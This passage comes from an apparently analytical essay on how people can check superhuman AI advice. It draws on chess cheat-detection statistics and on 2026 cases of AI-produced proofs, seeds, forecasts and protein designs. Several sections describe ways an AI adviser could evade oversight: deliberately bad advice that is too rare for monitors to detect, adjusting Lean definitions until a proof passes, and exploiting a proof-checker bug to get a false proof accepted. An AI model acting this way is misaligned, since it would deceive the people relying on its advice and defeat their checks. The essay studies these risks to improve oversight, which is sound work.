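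| 5 | not tested with well-chosen moves | near 0% |
| 8 | not tested | 15% |
| 12 | not tested | 79% |
| 20 | not tested | 100% |

The rows describe different players. Keren's engines played complete games of chess, while Turk and Polson's numbers did not come from chess play, and the two studies selected the assisted moves differently. Neither measured benefit and detection together. Still, the results suggest that a player could gain a great deal from help that is too rare for a test of move quality to detect.

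Other tests may do better. Turk and Polson also compared their monitor with one that used only totals, such as the number of engine matches. Each was good at catching a kind of simulated cheating that the other largely missed, and a combined monitor caught both kinds. Given one cheating game and one honest game, the combined monitor ranked the cheating game as more suspicious 99% of the time for one kind of cheating and 94% for the other.

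Successful cheating also shows in a player's results. A player expected to average 0.5 points per game who instead averaged 0.69 over 40 games would score 7.6 points more than expected, at least 2.4 standard deviations. Officials would probably notice, but a young player who had improved quickly would produce the same results. Regan spent much of the pandemic estimating how strong young players had really become while their official ratings were frozen.

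### Suspicion without enough evidence

Even a former world champion's suspicions can't replace this kind of evidence. *Chess Signatures of Play* recounts a November 2023 dispute in which Vladimir Kramnik publicly suggested that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, was too unlikely to have scored 45.5 points from 46 online games honestly. But a rare streak, like a high z-score, doesn't prove cheating alone. Chess.com found no cheating, and a later statistical analysis estimated a probability of about 99.6% that Nakamura had played honestly.

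FIDE later brought a disciplinary case over Kramnik's statements about other players, including the grandmasters David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky. Naroditsky, who died in October 2025, had denied cheating. The charges included making reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations (FIDE, 2026). In July 2026, FIDE's ethics commission found that Kramnik had publicly linked identifiable players to cheating without sufficient verification, and that this and related conduct broke several rules. It dismissed some other charges and banned him for two years, with the second year suspended.

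The commission didn't rule on whether Kramnik's statistical method works, because he hadn't fully disclosed it. Kramnik called the verdict unlawful, according to ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026). He appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, as reported in RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

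### What a judge of superhuman advice would have

Officials can detect cheating because they have an engine stronger than any human suspect, a model of honest play and many moves to analyse. Determining whether a player or an engine found a move is much harder than obtaining the move, which takes a cheat with an engine only seconds. Fully testing one game takes hours, and a conclusive result usually requires more games. Verification asymmetry, where checking an answer is easier than producing it, therefore explains little of the officials' success.

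A judge of superhuman advice would usually lack the stronger engine. If a more capable adviser existed and the judge could trust it, the judge could ask it for advice instead. A second system of similar ability would help only if it didn't share the first one's flaws and the judge could settle their disagreements.

The judge would also struggle to build a model of honest advice. Regan could learn from large archives of in-person games because, by his estimate, nearly everyone in them was honest, and he knew each player's strength from their rating. The judge would have no such assurance about an archive of an AI system's past recommendations. If the system had given bad advice from the start, the judge would build that advice into the model as normal. A new system might also differ from the archive only because it was better, like the young players who had outgrown their ratings.

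A widely used system may give more recommendations in a day than a chess player makes moves in a lifetime, so large samples are easier to collect than in chess. But someone has to grade the recommendations. For some kinds of advice, such as short-term forecasts, the judge can eventually compare the advice with what happened and look for an unusual number of failures.

But this takes time. Suppose 5% of an honest adviser's recommendations turn out badly, and a hostile adviser adds one deliberately bad recommendation in every 100, raising the failure rate to 6%. The judge would need to see the results of about 4,300 recommendations before the difference typically reached z = 3. By then, the adviser would have given about 43 deliberately bad recommendations.

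## How AI results beyond most checkers' competence were checked in 2026

People can check some superhuman answers without a stronger adviser, though chess officials need an engine stronger than a player they suspect of cheating. In 2026, AI systems produced several answers that human experts had sought for decades. A computer could check some of them in less than a second, while others needed months of waiting or laboratory work. For some kinds of advice, no test exists.

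### The curve seeds

Much of the web's security relies on elliptic curves, equations whose parameters the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Valsorda, a cryptographer, explains that some of these parameters were derived by running an arbitrary number, called a seed, through the hash function SHA-1. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce curves it could break.

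The seeds for NIST's elliptic curves were rumoured to be hashes of English sentences. Schneier recounts in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that Jerry Solinas, who picked the seeds, died in early 2023. The bounty offered $12,000 for the answer, but people searched for the right phrase without success. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found the origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

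Anyone can test this explanation by starting the generator at the proposed time and comparing its output with the published seed. A seed has 160 bits, so a wrong explanation would match it by luck about once in 10⁴⁸ attempts. Finding the explanation was hard because the searcher first had to guess what kind of source to look for. If the clock counted seconds, a year would contain only about 31.5 million starting values, which a computer can try quickly, but someone who assumed the source was a sentence would not try them.

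Valsorda, who had announced the bounty three years earlier, reproduced the result the same month. The match shows how the seeds were made, but it doesn't rule out that someone tried many starting times and kept one that gave a weak curve. That would require a weakness that is common enough to turn up in such a search but that nobody outside the agency has found since. A backdoor is therefore much less plausible than it was before the match.

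### What Lean checks

A mathematical proof is harder to check than a seed because every step has to be right. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They write three things:

1. A definition: a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself.
2. A statement: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
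3. A proof: if a = k + k and b = m + m, then a + b = (k + m) + (k + m).

Lean turns the proof into elementary steps. A relatively small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. If the proof had k × m where it should have k + m, the kernel would reject it. As with the certificates in complexity theory, the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why.

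But the kernel doesn't check whether a definition matches what its author meant. If "even" were mistakenly defined as "multiple of four", the kernel would accept a valid proof about multiples of four that was labelled as a theorem about even numbers. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a similar example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version leaves out the word "positive", which makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone could disprove this version in Lean and announce that Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong.

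An expert in Lean can usually spot such mistakes quickly, but some statements depend on a great many definitions. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines beyond the standard library. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the proof relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove. This evidence is weaker if the same AI system wrote both the definitions and the proof, because it could have adjusted the definitions until the proof worked.

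The Lean code may also cover less than the paper it comes with. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about one time in eight.

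In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents proved that the equations describing how fluids flow can "blow up". In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate all of it faithfully. The mismatch between the proofs matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it. But if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a valid Lean proof establishes it even if the written proof contains a mistake.

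### Three theorems

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition in a list. Each condition links three choices, as in "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the problem grows exponentially with the number of choices. OpenAI refuted it in October with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

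OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound on the algorithm's running time than its paper does, but still refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Two computer scientists posted simpler proofs within days. OpenAI also arranged for three experts to verify and study the proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an even simpler refutation from a month later. Human experts hadn't found the algorithm in 27 years, but they could explain why it works within days of seeing it.

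According to the theorem VP ≠ VNP, a certain kind of shortcut for calculations doesn't exist. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, each formula adds or subtracts about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids most of this work. Under the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) sets out. Nobody could confirm this by trying shortcuts one at a time, so a checker needs a proof that rules out all of them.

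Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP≠VNP less than four hours apart in November. Anthropic's consists of a 70-page paper and 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson admitted the next day that he understood little of the arguments so far, but in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) he considers the Lean versions stronger evidence of correctness than journals normally demand. Two days later, 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that no mathematician had checked Anthropic's whole proof by hand. People still had to confirm that the Lean definitions described the right problem, but that is a much smaller job than following the proof.

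The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Under the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, all of the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from a regular set that mathematicians already understood. According to the timeline in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude between 6 October and 16 November. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading the code nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months.

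Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about a proof of this kind. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them the day after the release:

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what was meant? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, where experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
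| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the two and found a match |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The first answer gave more protection than it might seem to, because the statement existed before the proof and Claude could not choose a more convenient one. The statement is also only a few lines long, though it relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

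Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the fastest checker took just over three minutes on a powerful computer and another took 28. Some slower runs were still going two days later. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company behind the proof, but other people's results didn't depend on it. Nobody could yet explain the proof in full, including Alpöge, who hadn't mastered large parts of it. Checking that the theorem is true was therefore far easier than proving it, but understanding why it is true was still hard.

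Equipment can also limit who is able to check. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own computer ran out of memory. He compiled the code on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him.

### When the checker has a bug

An adviser that can't prove a theorem might instead look for a bug that makes the kernel accept a false proof. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number N with 3N + 1, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug, and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it because of a different bug.

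Three days later, another user reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean. He argues that independent checkers still work because the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one of which had already been fixed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more skeptical and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and the old version of nanoda accepted, so using both checkers gave much less protection than two independent checks would have.

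Lean's developers responded by adding con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a contradiction. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche was also the fastest checker of the Riemann proof, so a program Claude wrote helped to check other work by Claude. Trust in con-leche still depends partly on Lean's official kernel, which checked its proof, on the programs that run con-leche and on the consistency of set theory. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, writes that he hadn't seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless someone had asked it to.

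### Proofs that people had to read

When a proof has no formal version, mathematicians have to follow the argument themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. The proof applied existing tools in a new way, which probably made it easier for them to follow.

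Similarly, in November three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, and that they had carefully verified and then simplified those ideas. The checkers were experts in the field who hadn't found the answer themselves.

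Gasarch (2026) says in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most of the papers in OpenAI's October release were hard to read even for experts. About 400 of the 722 papers had no Lean code, and three of those had been retracted over a sign error by mid-November. That is less than 1%, but the true share of flawed papers could be higher because experts hadn't yet checked them all.

Rejecting a proof can be much quicker than accepting one. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by a different author that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

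### Forecasts

Anyone can check a forecast once the event has happened or failed to happen, but even an expert can't check it before then. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)², with an outcome of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. If it happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, so the overconfident forecaster looks better. If it doesn't, their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.81. Over many such events, the accurate forecaster averages 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.25, but the accurate forecaster needs about 60 events to have a roughly 95% chance of being ahead.

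Agence France-Presse reported that AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, and that no AI had previously won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. In a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters scored only 0.26 points per question more than a team of the ten best bots, on Metaculus's scale. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* calls this a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that it was 20 points.

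These results are little help in judging whether a particular forecast is right. Someone who has to act on a bot's 90% forecast today must rely on the bot's track record. If that record consists of questions settled within months, it is weaker evidence about what will happen in 2040. The bots also have not proved far better than the best human forecasters, so these contests are only a partial stand-in for superhuman forecasts.

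### Laboratory tests

Proteins that bind to a chosen target, such as part of a virus, can be useful as drugs, but a scientist usually can't tell by looking at a design whether it will bind. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

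An adviser that is wrong 89% of the time can still be useful if there is a good test of its suggestions. If each protein design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 26 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. The scientists wouldn't need to know why the others failed. But a binding test doesn't show whether a protein is safe or works in a patient, which takes much longer to find out.

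In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Other researchers can quickly confirm the DNA sequences by looking them up, but they need slower experiments to learn what the enzymes do. Their function was still unknown in early October.

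It was also hard to tell who found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them. Outsiders can't easily check either account because the evidence is in private records.

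Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and a backlog can also grow for other reasons, such as a cut in laboratory funding.

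If a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a month and AI helps its scientists produce 30, the backlog grows by ten a month, however good the hypotheses are. The scientists must then judge which ones to test before seeing the results, which makes them weak evaluators again.

### The successes that people hear about

The results above are a selected sample. OpenAI's October release covered 372 major open problems, but *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that its AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. If the 372 were all it solved, it must have attempted more than 3,700. The release doesn't show how many of the failures looked like successes before someone checked them, so a judge can't use it to estimate the base rate of bad answers.

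Published results are also selected by type of problem, because AI companies can train models on problems with reliable tests and confidently announce the results that pass. A good record in machine-checked mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how often the same system is right when no such test exists. Forecasting contests avoid part of this selection because they score the bots' failures as well as their successes, but they too are limited to questions with clear answers.

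### Advice with no test

Mathematicians can check a proof, but not advice about which problem to work on or which side of a conjecture to try to prove. Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks human progress on Erdős's unit-distance problem was probably limited by the belief that his conjecture was true (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). For 80 years, advice to try to prove it seemed sensible, and a failed attempt didn't show that the advice was bad, because true conjectures can also resist proof for decades.

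The Exponential Time Hypothesis influenced research in a similar way. It implied that certain well-known algorithms were close to the best possible, so researchers had less reason to look for much faster ones. Fortnow points out that some of these conclusions may still be true even though the hypothesis is false, so researchers don't know which of their choices were wrong.

Experts can use related results that can be tested, but these may provide little evidence. Aaronson had been 97% confident that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. He lowered this to 95% when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and raised it to 96% when AI proved VP ≠ VNP, though these were among the field's most important results in decades.

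Checkers can sometimes turn policy advice into forecasts. Suppose an adviser recommends closing a street to cars and predicts 20% fewer accidents if the city does so and no change if it doesn't. The city can score only the prediction for the option it chooses, and accidents might have fallen anyway. With 40 similar streets, it could close 20 at random and compare them with the rest. But a government choosing how to respond to a rival's military threat has only one case and may not learn for years, if ever, whether the advice was good.
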